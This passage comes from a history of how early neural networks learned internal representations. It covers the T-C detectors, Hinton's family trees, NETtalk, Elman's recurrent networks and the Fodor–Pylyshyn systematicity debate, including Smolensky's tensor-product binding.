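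Spare units make training more reliable. According to the *Nature* paper, poor local minima had appeared only in networks with barely enough connections, and extra connections provide paths around the barriers between such minima and better solutions. Hinton added in 1989 that there are usually "a very large number of qualitatively different perfect solutions", so training does not need to find one particular set of weights. This also means that separate training runs can reach different solutions.

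Having more hidden units than a task requires also makes a network harder to understand. Rumelhart and colleagues warned that most of their examples had hidden units that were unusually easy to interpret. Much more often, and especially in networks with spare units, they could not readily interpret individual units. They explained that the networks had little tendency to develop local representations, so what mattered was the pattern across all the hidden units. The clearest examples therefore come from unusually small networks and do not show how often larger ones develop recognisable features.

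### Four ways to tell a T from a C

The T-C problem provides the most direct evidence about whether separate runs converge. A network must classify a block letter made of five squares as a T or a C. The T has a crossbar of three squares and a stem of two, and the C has a spine of three squares and two arms of one. Each letter appears in four orientations, for a total of eight patterns. The distances between pairs of squares are the same in both letters, so Minsky and Papert had classified the task as order three, meaning that at least some features must depend on three squares at once.

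Rumelhart and colleagues arranged the hidden units in a grid and connected each one to a 3-by-3 patch of the input. They kept the weights the same for all the hidden units by adding up the changes that backpropagation computed for each unit and applying the total to all of them. The hidden units were therefore copies of one detector, so the network's answer did not depend on the letter's position. Fukushima had used a similar arrangement in an earlier vision network. Training had to find only the detector and how to use it, and each run took between 5,000 and 10,000 presentations of the eight patterns.

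This design makes it easy to compare runs, because each solution comes down to one small grid of weights. Different runs produced four kinds of detector:

| Detector | Weights | Effect of a T | Effect of a C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protrusion | +2 in the centre, −1 around it | One unit receives +1 | No unit receives more than 0 |
| Vertical bar | +1 in the middle column, −1 on both sides | One unit receives +2 | No unit receives more than +1 |
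| Diagonal bar | Favour squares along a diagonal | Five units come on | Three units come on |
| Compactness | −2 everywhere, with a positive bias | 21 units go off | 20 units go off |

The protrusion detector responds to the square at the end of the T's stem. When a unit's patch is centred on that square, the only other square of the letter it contains is the next one along the stem, so the unit receives 2 − 1 = 1. A patch centred on the end of a C's arm contains at least two other squares of the letter, so the unit receives at most 0. With a suitable bias, exactly one hidden unit turns on for a T and none for a C.

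The vertical bar detector can reach a total of 2 for a T in any orientation. If the T lies on its side, its crossbar fills the middle column and contributes 3, while the adjacent square of the stem subtracts 1. If the T is upright or upside down, the two squares of its stem contribute 2, with the crossbar outside the patch. The spine of a C also contributes 3 when it is vertical, but each of the two arms subtracts 1, leaving 1.

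Each unit in the compactness detector is on by default and turns off if any square of the letter, whichever part it belongs to, falls in the unit's patch. A letter therefore turns off every unit whose patch is centred on one of its squares or on a neighbouring square, including diagonal neighbours. The crossbar of a T turns off 15 units, in three rows of five, and each of the two squares in the stem turns off three more, for a total of 21. The spine of a C also turns off 15, but its two arms add only five because their surroundings overlap by one unit, for a total of 20. The network distinguishes the letters by this difference of one unit.

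All four detectors solve the task, so correct outputs on the training patterns do not determine which feature a network uses. The detectors can also give different answers on new shapes. For example, a plus sign made of five squares switches off 21 compactness units, the same number as a T, so a network with the compactness detector would classify it as a T. A network with the protrusion detector would classify it as a C, because the end of each arm has three neighbours in the patch and no total rises above 0. The two letters do differ in compactness, but compactness works here partly because the network only has to tell these two shapes apart.

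Rumelhart and colleagues reported that the compactness detector was the most common across runs, though they gave no counts. They attributed this to the path of training. At first, the random weights push the output in the wrong direction as often as the right one, so the error is lowest when the output stays near 0.5. The network can keep it there by turning off the hidden units that feed the output, for example by making their connections from the inputs negative. Some of these connections later become positive, but most stay negative, which favours detectors that are on until an input turns them off. Separate runs therefore agreed more often than chance might suggest, because of how training began and not because of the shapes of the letters.

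### The family trees

In the associative memories of the previous decade, the experimenter chose which concepts had similar patterns. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, tested whether a network could learn these similarities instead. He used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and 12 people in each. Each tree had two pairs of grandparents, six people in the middle generation, and a brother and sister in the youngest.

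The trees used 12 relationships: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to name everyone who fit. The trees contain 104 such facts, if questions with two correct answers count once. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and kept four for testing.

The input had one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships, and the output had one unit for each person. This coding made all the people equally similar, so it gave no information about who was English, who was old or who was related to whom. The person units fed six hidden units, and the relationship units fed a separate six. Both groups fed a layer of 12 units, which fed another layer of six and then the output. All the information about the input person therefore had to pass through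 six units, which forced the network to represent each person as a pattern of activity across several units.

After training the network for 1,500 sweeps through the 100 facts, Hinton examined the weights into the six person units. One unit mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Another encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle one, and a third encoded a person's branch of the family. Most of the units ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as the Italian in the corresponding position, and what the network learned about one family could help with the other.

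These features make the facts easier to express because one rule can cover many of them. For example, the father of someone in the middle generation belongs to the oldest generation, and the father of an Italian is Italian. Hinton called such rules micro-inferences. In 1986, he avoided the question of whether the network "really understands" what old means. A unit divides the people into groups, and a set of units is good if its divisions help to express the regularities.

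None of the six person units encoded sex. According to Hinton, the chosen relationships made it redundant. A father is always male and an aunt is always female, so the relationship alone determines the sex of the answer, and one of the six relationship units was devoted to predicting it. If the facts had included "spouse", the network would have needed the first person's sex to determine the sex of the answer. The features therefore reflected what the questions required, even though this left out an important fact about the people.

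Hinton had also changed the training to make the weights easier to interpret. After every update, he shrank each weight by 0.2%, a method called weight decay. A weight that does nothing to reduce the error shrinks towards zero, while a useful one settles at the size where the decay balances backpropagation's updates. A weight's final size therefore indicates how useful it is. Plaut and Hinton (1987), in *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, explained that training with weight decay trades off a small error against a small sum of squared weights.

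The network reached negligible error in 573 sweeps without weight decay, but the published features come from the 1,500 sweeps with it. They are therefore evidence about training for correct outputs and small weights together, in a network with a narrow bottleneck, and not about whether correct outputs alone produce meaningful features. Weight decay also does not always give the simplest representation. Hinton noted that it can lead two units to do the same job with half-sized weights, because (½w)² + (½w)² is less than w².

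The unit labels came from inspecting the weights by eye. Both 1986 papers identify unit 6 as the family-branch unit, while Hinton's 1989 review identifies unit 4. Hinton reported no interventions on the person units, such as changing the generation unit's activity to see whether the answer moved to another generation. The size of the weights suggests that the network used these features, but it is not direct evidence that it did.

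### Answers to new cases

Hinton also tested the network on the four facts he had kept out of training. He trained it twice from different random weights. One run got all four right and the other got three, where a right answer meant an activity above 0.5 for the correct person and below 0.5 for everyone else. Matching people directly to their usual answers would have failed, because the first person in each test question had appeared in training only with other answers. In every test, the network also slightly activated the corresponding person in the other family, as one would expect if the two trees shared hidden patterns.

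Seven correct answers out of eight is encouraging, but the test was very small. Paccanaro and Hinton report in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding* that the 1986 network generalised poorly when many facts were left out of its training. Their method represented each person as a list of numbers and each relationship as a matrix that approximately maps one person's list to another's. After training on 84 of the 112 facts (counting each correct answer separately), it could usually complete all 112. The facts therefore contained enough information for much better generalisation than the original network achieved with backpropagation.

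Most of the small demonstrations in the 1985 report did not test generalisation, because the networks trained on every possible case. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that on such small problems, training sometimes produced solutions that did not generalise properly. They did test generalisation in one network, which learned sequences whose first two letters determined the next four digits. After training on 20 sequences, the network completed four of five new ones correctly. When they trained it again from different starting weights, it completed all five.

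A network could also learn patterns that held only in its training examples. Plaut and Hinton trained one with 24 hidden units to tell whether a tone in a noisy signal rose at the beginning or stayed level. When they reused the same 1,000 examples, the network learned accidental patterns in the noise and did poorly on new signals. They then generated new examples throughout training, so accidental patterns stopped being useful. The network reached 97.8% accuracy, and the weights into its hidden units were concentrated on the parts of the signal where a rise could occur.

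The family-tree experiment provides little evidence about whether separate networks converge on the same representations. Hinton reported test scores for two runs but displayed the person units of only one, so readers cannot tell whether both networks encoded nationality, generation and branch. Paccanaro and Hinton later found that their own method generally reached different solutions from different starting points, although the solutions almost always generalised equally well.

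## NETtalk, Elman's networks and the first comparisons between training runs, 1987–1993

NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, provided an early direct test of whether separate training runs produce the same internal representations. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987), Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained many versions of it with backpropagation and compared the hidden layers of three that had started from different random weights.

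### Learning to pronounce English

English spelling mixes rules with exceptions. The "a" is long in "brave" and "gave", for example, but not in "have". NETtalk receives text through a seven-letter window that moves one letter at a time. It has to produce the sound of the middle letter, using the three letters on either side as context.

Each position in the window has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. Only one is on at a time. The window's 203 input units feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Of these, 21 stand for features of speech sounds, such as voicing or the place in the mouth where the sound forms, and five mark stress and syllable boundaries. The network's answer is the phoneme, or elementary speech sound, whose features best match the output. The hidden layer has 203 × 80 = 16,240 incoming weights and 80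 × 26 = 2,080 outgoing weights. The published total of 18,629 also includes a threshold for each of the 309 units, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1988) explain in *Learning and Representation in Connectionist Models*.

A network with no hidden units, with its inputs connected directly to its outputs, chose the correct phoneme 82% of the time on the 1,000 most common English words. Networks with 80 and 120 hidden units reached 95% and 98%. Most of the task therefore needs no hidden layer. Hidden units help with the remaining letters, whose sounds depend on combinations of neighbouring letters.

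Sejnowski and Rosenberg offered two reasons to think that the network had not memorised its words. First, the network with 120 hidden units, trained only on the 1,000 common words, chose the correct phoneme 77% of the time on a dictionary of 20,012 words. Second, the network needs far less storage than the dictionary. Randomly changing every weight by up to 0.5 had little effect, so they estimated that each weight needs only about 4 bits of precision. At that precision the standard network takes up about 80,000 bits, compared with nearly 2,000,000 for the dictionary.

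The storage argument shows that the network could not hold the whole dictionary word by word. But Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed the hidden layer of a network trained on only 1,000 words. At the dictionary's average of about 100 bits per word, those words would take up roughly 100,000 bits, close to the network's capacity. The score on new words is better evidence, although they did not report how a network without hidden units would have done on the same dictionary.

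### Clustering the hidden states

On average, about 20% of NETtalk's hidden units were highly active for any one letter. A few were easy to interpret, including one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in encoding several regularities. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore studied the whole pattern of hidden activity instead of trying to interpret each unit separately.

They first passed the training words through the network and recorded the activities of the 80 hidden units for each letter. They sorted these hidden states by letter and sound, so that "c" pronounced as in "cat" and "c" pronounced as in "cent" went into separate groups. Averaging the hidden states for each of the 79 letter-to-sound pairs gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space.

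The last step was hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree by repeatedly joining the two closest groups. In the version they used, the distance between two groups is the distance between their two members that are farthest apart. Given four points at positions 0, 1, 5 and 7 on a line, the method first joins 0 and 1, at distance 1, and then 5 and 7, at distance 2. It then joins the two pairs at distance 7, the distance between 0 and 7.

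NETtalk's tree separated vowels completely from consonants at the top. Below that, vowels were grouped mainly by letter, so the different sounds of "a" were grouped together. Consonants were grouped more by similarity of sound.

### Three networks from three random starts

Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees had the same hierarchies, apart from some details. They could not match individual units across networks by function, but they could match patterns of activity over groups of units, such as the patterns that distinguished vowels from consonants. They concluded that neuroscientists, too, should look for stable properties "at the level of functional groupings of cells" rather than in single neurons or synapses.

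This result separates several meanings of "the same representation". The three networks agreed, at least roughly, on which letter-to-sound pairs were similar, although their weights differed and they do not seem to have had the same units in a different order. This agreement would be expected if the networks held nearly the same arrangement of points, rotated differently in each, but the trees are not enough to establish that. With this clustering method, the shape of a tree depends only on how the distances rank by size. If every distance in one network were the square of the corresponding distance in another, the two trees would still join the same groups in the same order.

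The evidence is also thin, because it comes from three networks with one architecture, trained on one set of words. Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared the trees by eye and did not measure how well they matched. A tree of 79 items has 78 joins, and "some differences in the details" could mean that the networks disagreed on a few joins or on many. They also gave no baseline, such as the agreement between untrained networks. Still, this was a direct comparison of hidden layers across training runs on a fairly realistic task.

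### Predicting the next word

NETtalk received all its context at once. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman used a network that receives one word at a time and carries information about earlier words in its hidden layer. In this simple recurrent network, a set of context units stores a copy of the previous hidden state. At each step, the hidden units combine the copy with the current word:

hₜ = f(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

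Here xₜ is the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, W and U are tables of trainable weights, b is the list of biases and f is the activation function. The hidden state therefore acts as a memory, and training determines what it keeps.

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained such a network, with 150 hidden units, to predict the next word in a stream of 27,354 words. A program had generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", and joined them without breaks. Each of the 29 different words had its own input unit, so the inputs, like those in Hinton's family trees, contained no information about which words were nouns or which nouns were animals.

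No network could predict every word, because many different words can follow "woman". Elman therefore compared the network's outputs with how often each word came next in the same context. He measured their similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions. After six passes through the stream, the average cosine was 0.916.

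Elman then averaged the hidden states for each word over all its occurrences and clustered the 29 averages into a tree. The tree separated verbs from nouns, and divided the verbs by whether they always, sometimes or never took a direct object. The nouns split into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns split further into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Among the inanimate nouns, food and breakable objects formed separate groups.

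The sentence generator had used 13 classes of words to decide which words could go together, so the network had recovered distinctions that shaped the order of its training words. The network had no information about what the words referred to. The psychologist Jay McClelland joked that the task was like trying to learn a language by listening to the radio.

### Does averaging create the clusters?

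The researcher Tony Plate warned Elman that the average hidden states might form such clusters even without learning. A hidden state in this network depends on the preceding words as well as the current one. The words "glass" and "plate" both follow verbs such as "smash" and "break", so their averages would contain similar traces of those verbs. The averages could therefore be close together even if the network had learned nothing about the two words.

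Elman's tree separates food from breakable objects, although the distinction doesn't help predict the next word. In the sentence templates, both classes appear only as the last word of a sentence, and the sentences are in random order, so what follows "bread" is no different from what follows "glass". The verbs before them do differ, since people eat bread and smash glasses. The separation may therefore be a trace of the preceding verb, which the hidden state carries but the output doesn't use.

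The same concern applies to another of Elman's tests. He replaced "man" everywhere with a new word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the trained network without training it further. Zog appeared in the tree where "man" had been. Elman compared this to guessing the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its context. But if zog had an input unit that was off throughout training, backpropagation would never have changed its outgoing weights, because each change is proportional to the unit's activity. Zog's place in the tree would then come from the surrounding words, not from anything the network had learned about zog.

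As a check, Elman clustered the individual hidden states without averaging them. He reported that every occurrence of a word fell within that word's own branch and that the larger groups were the same as before. Within the branches for "boy" and "girl", occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly separated from those at the end. Averaging therefore cannot be the sole cause of the tree, but context may still have shaped it, because individual hidden states also depend partly on earlier words. Running this analysis on an untrained network would show how much of the tree comes from the architecture and the word order alone.

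### Embedded clauses

Unlike its class, a word's role changes from sentence to sentence. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) tested whether hidden states could also keep track of grammatical structure. He trained a network with 70 hidden units on sentences with clauses inside other clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". To predict "feed" rather than "feeds", the network must retain the plural number of "boys" through a clause whose subject and verb are singular. It must also predict that no object follows "chases", because "boys" already fills that role. The trained network made both predictions correctly.

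Elman used principal component analysis to find out how. This method turns the axes of the hidden space so that the first axis runs along the direction in which the hidden states vary most. The second axis runs along the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The new axes need not line up with individual hidden units. Elman then followed the hidden state from word to word along selected axes:

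| Component | What the position indicated |
|---|---|
| 2 | Whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural |
| 1 and 3 | Whether a noun was subject or object, and whether a verb took an object |
| 4 | Whether the word was a noun or a verb |
| 1 and 11 | How deeply a clause was embedded, and which noun it described |

Along the second component, the paths of the sentences "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" stayed apart through the embedded clause and came together at the main verb, after which the number of the main subject no longer mattered. The difference lasted as long as the task required it, which supports the idea that the network used it.

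In an embedded clause, the hidden state followed roughly the same path as in a simple sentence, but in a different region of the space. Each further level of embedding shifted the path again. The pattern became unreliable after about three levels, which caused the most problems in sentences where embedded clauses came between a subject and its verb. Elman argued from these results that distributed representations can encode grammatical structure, a claim that soon became part of the dispute with the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn.

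Principal components show what varies in the hidden states, but not whether the output depends on that variation. Elman noticed that the network distinguished successive clauses even in sentences where nothing about the earlier clause affected what could come next. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had trained the same kind of network on strings from a small artificial grammar with a known set of states. The network learned to recognise the strings perfectly, and its hidden states encoded the path taken through the grammar. According to Elman, this encoding was more detailed than the task required. To test whether Elman's network used the difference between singular and plural, one could move the hidden state along the second component from "plural" to "singular" and see whether the predicted verb changed from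 "feed" to "feeds".

### Does training have to start small?

In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) reported that this kind of network failed when it trained on the full mixture of simple and complex sentences from the beginning. It succeeded when the share of complex sentences rose in stages from zero to 100%. It also succeeded on the full mixture when Elman limited its memory at first by resetting the context units after every three or four words, then lengthened the interval between resets in stages.

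Elman explained that the network learns from simple sentences about nouns and verbs, singular and plural, and which verbs take objects, without the complication of long-distance dependencies. These early distinctions then guide later learning. In the network that failed, the hidden states were noisier and separated these features less clearly. Before training, the hidden states had "no discernible structure". This last observation is the kind of control that Plate's warning called for, although Elman gave no measurements and the network was not the one with the 29-word tree.

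If Elman was right, networks with the same architecture and final task can develop different internal representations depending on the order of their training examples. He repeated the successes and failures several times with different starting weights and architectures. He reported how well these networks learned the task, but did not report whether their hidden states agreed.

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, could not reproduce the advantage of starting small. They used a network with 70 hidden units and six versions of a grammar much like Elman's. Five of the versions added restrictions on meaning, for example that only people can walk a dog. They did 20 runs for each combination of version and training order, 240 in all. Starting with simple sentences did not give better predictions in any of the six versions, and overall it gave worse ones.

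Rohde and Plaut then copied Elman's settings as closely as they could, including his very small starting weights, his learning rate and his measure of error. Starting with the full language still gave a lower error than starting with simple sentences, 0.088 against 0.107. But both figures were more than 20 times the error of 0.0042 their own settings had produced on the same kind of grammar. The training settings mattered much more than the order of the sentences, and they may explain the poor performance that Elman had attributed to starting with complex material. Rohde and Plaut found a benefit from starting small in only one extreme case, where every sentence was complex and the embedded clauses had no connection with the main clause, not even agreement in number.

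They argued that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first without help, and that simplified sentences can lead a network to form inefficient representations that it later has to reorganise. Their results undermine Elman's evidence that the order of training matters for success. But they measured the networks' predictions, not their hidden states, so the results do not show whether networks that succeed by different routes have the same internal structure.

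### Comparisons with neurons

Other researchers compared trained networks with brains, which also develop internal representations through experience. In *A back-propagation programmed network that simulates response properties of a subset of posterior parietal neurons* (1988), David Zipser and the neuroscientist Richard Andersen modelled area 7a of the monkey's parietal cortex. Many neurons there respond to a light at a particular place on the retina, but how strongly they respond also depends on where the eyes are pointing.

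Zipser and Andersen trained a network to work out a light's position relative to the head from its position on the retina and the direction of the eyes. For example, if the eyes point 20 degrees left and the light falls 10 degrees to the right of the point of gaze, the light is 10 degrees left of straight ahead. After training, the hidden units responded to light at particular places on the retina, and the strength of their responses varied with eye position, much as in the recorded neurons. Zipser and Andersen took this as evidence that the neurons help to compute positions relative to the head, but did not conclude that the brain learns by backpropagation.

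Part of this resemblance could arise without training. Suppose a logistic hidden unit has a total input of −4, and a light adds 1. Its activity rises from 0.018 to 0.047, a factor of about 2.6. If a change in eye position adds 1 to both totals, the same light raises the activity from 0.047 to 0.119, a factor of about 2.5. Eye position changes the size of the response but barely affects the proportional increase in activity, because the unit adds its two inputs and passes the total through a curve. The shapes and arrangement of the responses are better evidence of learning, if they match the neurons more closely after training than before.

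In *Network model of shape-from-shading* (1988), Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network with 27 hidden units to determine the curvature of simple surfaces from shaded images. The direction of the light varied, so the network could not rely on brightness alone. Many of its hidden units came to respond best to bars or edges at particular orientations, like neurons in the visual cortex. Neuroscientists had often interpreted such neurons as detectors of bars and edges, but this network was trained only on images of smoothly curved surfaces.

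Lehky and Sejnowski therefore argued that a unit's function depends on where its output goes as well as on what activates it. They examined the outgoing weights and found that some units mainly helped judge the orientation of the curvature, while others helped distinguish convex surfaces from concave ones. Likewise, the cluster trees for NETtalk and Elman's networks show which inputs produce similar hidden states, but not how the rest of the network uses those states.

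### Hanson and Burr, and the missing controls

The psychologist Stephen Hanson, who had helped with the statistical analysis of NETtalk, reviewed work of this kind with David Burr in *What connectionist models learn* (1990). They argued that connectionist models were distinctive because researchers could use them to study systematically how learning and representation affect each other, not because the models had distributed representations or lacked explicit rules. They illustrated this by analysing several large networks.

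Such a study has to separate what a network learns from what its designers put into the training data. NETtalk's target outputs already distinguished vowels from consonants. Every vowel's code included a feature for vowel height, which ordinary consonants lacked, and the stress outputs also marked vowels and consonants differently. The feature codes for the sounds of "b" and "p" differed in one unit, while those for "b" and the vowel in "bake" differed in six. A hidden layer that followed the similarities among the targets would therefore separate vowels from consonants, and three separately trained networks would all do so for the same reason.

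But the targets cannot explain the whole tree. Clustering the letter-to-sound pairs by target alone would group them by sound, while clustering them by the middle letter of the input would group them by spelling. NETtalk's vowels grouped mainly by spelling and its consonants more by sound, which suggests that the hidden layer combined the two kinds of similarity in a way that neither the inputs nor the targets specified.

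Several controls would test this. One is to apply the same clustering to the inputs, the targets and the hidden states of untrained networks. Another is to shuffle the feature codes among the phonemes and train new networks. English letters would still map to the same phonemes, but "b" and "p" would no longer have similar targets. If vowels and consonants still separated, the similarities among the original codes could not be the reason. To test for convergence, researchers would also need to score the agreement between networks numerically and check whether separately trained networks agree more closely than expected from their shared inputs and targets.

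## The philosophical dispute over learned representations, 1988–2000

Cluster trees such as NETtalk's suggested that training had organised hidden layers in a meaningful way, and philosophers soon disputed the significance of this. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that patterns of hidden activity lack parts that combine as words do in a sentence, so a network could have one ability without a closely related one. In 1992, Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore argued that no one could say when two networks with different hidden units share a concept. Their challenge led to a numerical score for how closely networks agree, which the comparison of NETtalk's trees had lacked.

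### The systematicity argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that connectionist networks contain representations. The philosopher William Ramsey later doubted that attributing representations to networks helps to explain their behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection was about how the representations combine. They defended the classical view that the mind operates on a system of symbols, which they called a language of thought, and that a complex thought contains simpler symbols as parts.

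Their main evidence was systematicity, the fact that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers do not have such gaps. Vocabulary is different, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". The argument runs roughly as follows:

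1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts, combined by the same rules.
3. Representations in a connectionist network do not have parts of this kind, so nothing in the architecture ties one thought to the other.
4. Therefore, at the level of mental representation, the mind is not a connectionist network.

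To support the third step, Fodor and Pylyshyn described a network that draws simple inferences. One unit stands for "P and Q and R", another for "P and Q", and a third for P. Connections from the first two units to the third let the network infer P from either premise. But "P and Q" is only the experimenter's label for a unit with no internal parts. A designer could leave out one connection, and the network would then draw only one of the inferences. A designer could just as easily build a network that simplified premises with one, three or five parts but not those with two, four or six.

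Spreading a thought over several units does not remove the problem. Hinton had proposed features that combine a word with its role, such as "John as agent" (the one who acts) and "John as patient" (the one acted on). "John loves the girl" then activates "John as agent" and "the girl as patient", while "The girl loves John" activates two other units. If "John as patient" is an input unit that stays off throughout training, its outgoing weights never change, as with Elman's "zog". The network therefore cannot learn how to use that unit from sentences with John as agent.

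Fodor and Pylyshyn also required each part of a representation to contribute about the same meaning wherever it occurs. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had suggested that connectionist patterns would not meet this condition. Comparing a can with coffee and a can without it would give one pattern for "coffee", while comparing a man with coffee and a man without it would give a different one. (In Elman's later networks, too, a noun's hidden state depended on whether it was subject or object.) Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with the inference that if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. This follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time, and they saw no way for merely similar meanings to guarantee the conclusion.

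A connectionist could answer by building a network whose states have parts that combine. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to such networks, but held that they only implement a classical symbol system, much as the circuits of an ordinary computer do. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists: a theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to the classical view.

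### Binding words to roles

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) answered with a way to build distributed patterns for whole sentences. Simply adding the patterns for the words would lose their roles. If John is (1, 0), Mary is (0, 1) and "loves" is (1, 1), the sum is (2, 2) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".

Smolensky therefore gave each role a pattern too. The tensor product of a word and a role is the set of all products of a number from the word's pattern and a number from the role's. Adding the tensor products for all the words gives the pattern for the sentence. For example, let the agent role be (1, 2, 2), the verb role (2, 1, −2) and the patient role (2, −2, 1). Each product then has two rows of three numbers:

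| Part of "John loves Mary" | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John as agent | 1, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Loves as verb | 2, 1, −2 | 2, 1, −2 |
| Mary as patient | 0, 0, 0 | 2, −2, 1 |
| Whole sentence | 3, 3, 0 | 4, −1, −1 |

Six units can hold the sentence, and no single unit stands for John. To find the agent, one multiplies each row by the agent pattern, number by number, adds the products and divides by 9, the sum of the squares in the agent pattern. The first row gives (3 + 6 + 0)/9 = 1 and the second gives (4 − 2 − 2)/9 = 0, so the agent is (1, 0), the pattern for John. The verb and patient patterns recover "loves" and Mary in the same way. "Mary loves John" has the same two rows in the opposite order, so the two sentences have different codes.

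Recovery is exact here because the three role patterns are at right angles to one another. Role patterns that are not at right angles also allow exact recovery, with a different calculation, as long as none of them is a weighted sum of the others. With three numbers per role, a fourth role would break this condition, and the recovered words could then contain traces of one another. Smolensky called this graceful saturation. His scheme also allows a sentence to be part of a larger one, because the six-number pattern can itself be bound to a role, but each further level of nesting in this example triples the number of units.

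Networks can also operate on such patterns without first taking them apart. To swap the agent and the patient, a network computes k = (−a + 4b + c)/9 for each row (a, b, c) and subtracts k times (−1, 4, 1) from that row. For the first row of "John loves Mary", k is 1, and (3, 3, 0) becomes (4, −1, −1). For the second row, k is −1, and (4, −1, −1) becomes (3, 3, 0), which gives "Mary loves John". One layer of linear units with fixed weights can do this for every sentence in the code, including sentences with new words. The operation depends on the sentence's structure, but the network never extracts John or Mary.

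The tensor-product reply challenges the dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed an influential test in 1990 for whether a representation is like a sentence. Producing it must also produce its parts, as writing "John loves Mary" also writes "John". The six numbers fail this test, although anyone who knows the role patterns can recover the parts from them. Smolensky did not want his networks merely to implement symbolic programs, because he thought this would leave them as brittle as those programs. He expected many soft constraints to act on the patterns in parallel, with symbols as a useful description of the information.

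### Designed codes and trained networks

The tensor-product code shows that a distributed pattern can represent the structure of a sentence, but not that training would find such a code. In the example above, someone chose the role patterns and worked out the weights that swap them. Smolensky considered the suggestion that a network with the right learning rule would find suitable representations by itself, as a child does. He replied that the learning procedures of 1990 did not seem powerful enough, and that even if a network did learn such a code, researchers would need an analysis like his to explain it.

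In 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin made a more general objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they granted that networks can be trained to be systematic, but pointed out that networks can equally be trained to recognise "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". So they considered any systematicity in a network a lucky accident, and they wanted an explanation that makes it a matter of natural law.

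Several philosophers replied that classical systems do not meet this demand either. A symbolic program can contain a rule that accepts "John" only as a subject, which would give it the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed to networks. Their example assumes that the subject and object of "loves" belong to one class of phrases. They cited evidence that children never treat the two differently, which supports the assumption about children but does not show that it follows from using symbols. David Chalmers objected in 1993 that their argument, if it worked, would apply to every neural network, including the brain and any network that implements a classical system.

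These replies weaken the inference from systematicity to classical architecture, but experiments are still needed to find out what training produces. In 1994 the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley made that question more precise by distinguishing degrees of systematicity. At the weakest degree, a network can handle new sequences of familiar words, which connectionist networks had clearly done. Strong systematicity requires it to recognise "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" never appeared as a subject in training. Strong semantic systematicity also requires it to process the new sentence's meaning correctly, not just judge whether the sentence is grammatical.

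Researchers claimed several successes over the next decade, and Hadley disputed most of them. In 2012, Peter Jansen and Scott Watter reported networks that judged the grammar of sentences accurately even when the words had never appeared in training. The networks' word codes included sensory and motor features of what the words stood for. Such features may already indicate which words are nouns and which are verbs, a problem that Elman's arbitrary word codes had avoided. Jansen and Watter answered that a child learning a new word has access to the same information.

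In 2018, João Loula, Marco Baroni and Brenden Lake trained recurrent networks to turn commands into sequences of actions. The networks correctly carried out "jump around right", although that phrase had never appeared in training. They did very badly on commands that were longer, or even shorter, than those in training. A network that had learned the meaning of each part and a general way to combine them should not have had this difficulty.

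Those failures come from small networks trained on one artificial language and are not a guide to what networks can do in 2026. Current language models write long programs and mathematical proofs, which require familiar parts in new combinations, so it is hard to argue that trained networks cannot have systematic abilities. Hadley's test is difficult to apply to these models because their training text is so large that it must contain almost every ordinary word in each grammatical position the word can take. The models' success also leaves the dilemma unresolved. If they are systematic without representations made of parts that combine, Fodor and Pylyshyn's second premise is wrong. If they do have such representations, Fodor and Pylyshyn could call the models implementations of a symbol system, though that system would have been learned rather than designed.

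### Concepts as positions in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland took a different view of what makes a hidden state meaningful. In 1989, he argued that concepts with similar meanings occupy nearby positions in a network's activation space, the space of its possible hidden states. He later illustrated this with a three-dimensional space in which faces that look alike lie close together. He thought the space people actually use for faces probably has at least 20 dimensions.

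Fodor and Lepore called this state-space semantics and asked when two people have the same space. In their 1992 book *Holism*, they argued that the axes must at least mean the same thing in both. If one axis in the first person's space stands for nose width, some axis in the second person's must too. But whether two axes have the same meaning is the same sort of question as whether two concepts do, so the theory assumes what it was supposed to explain.

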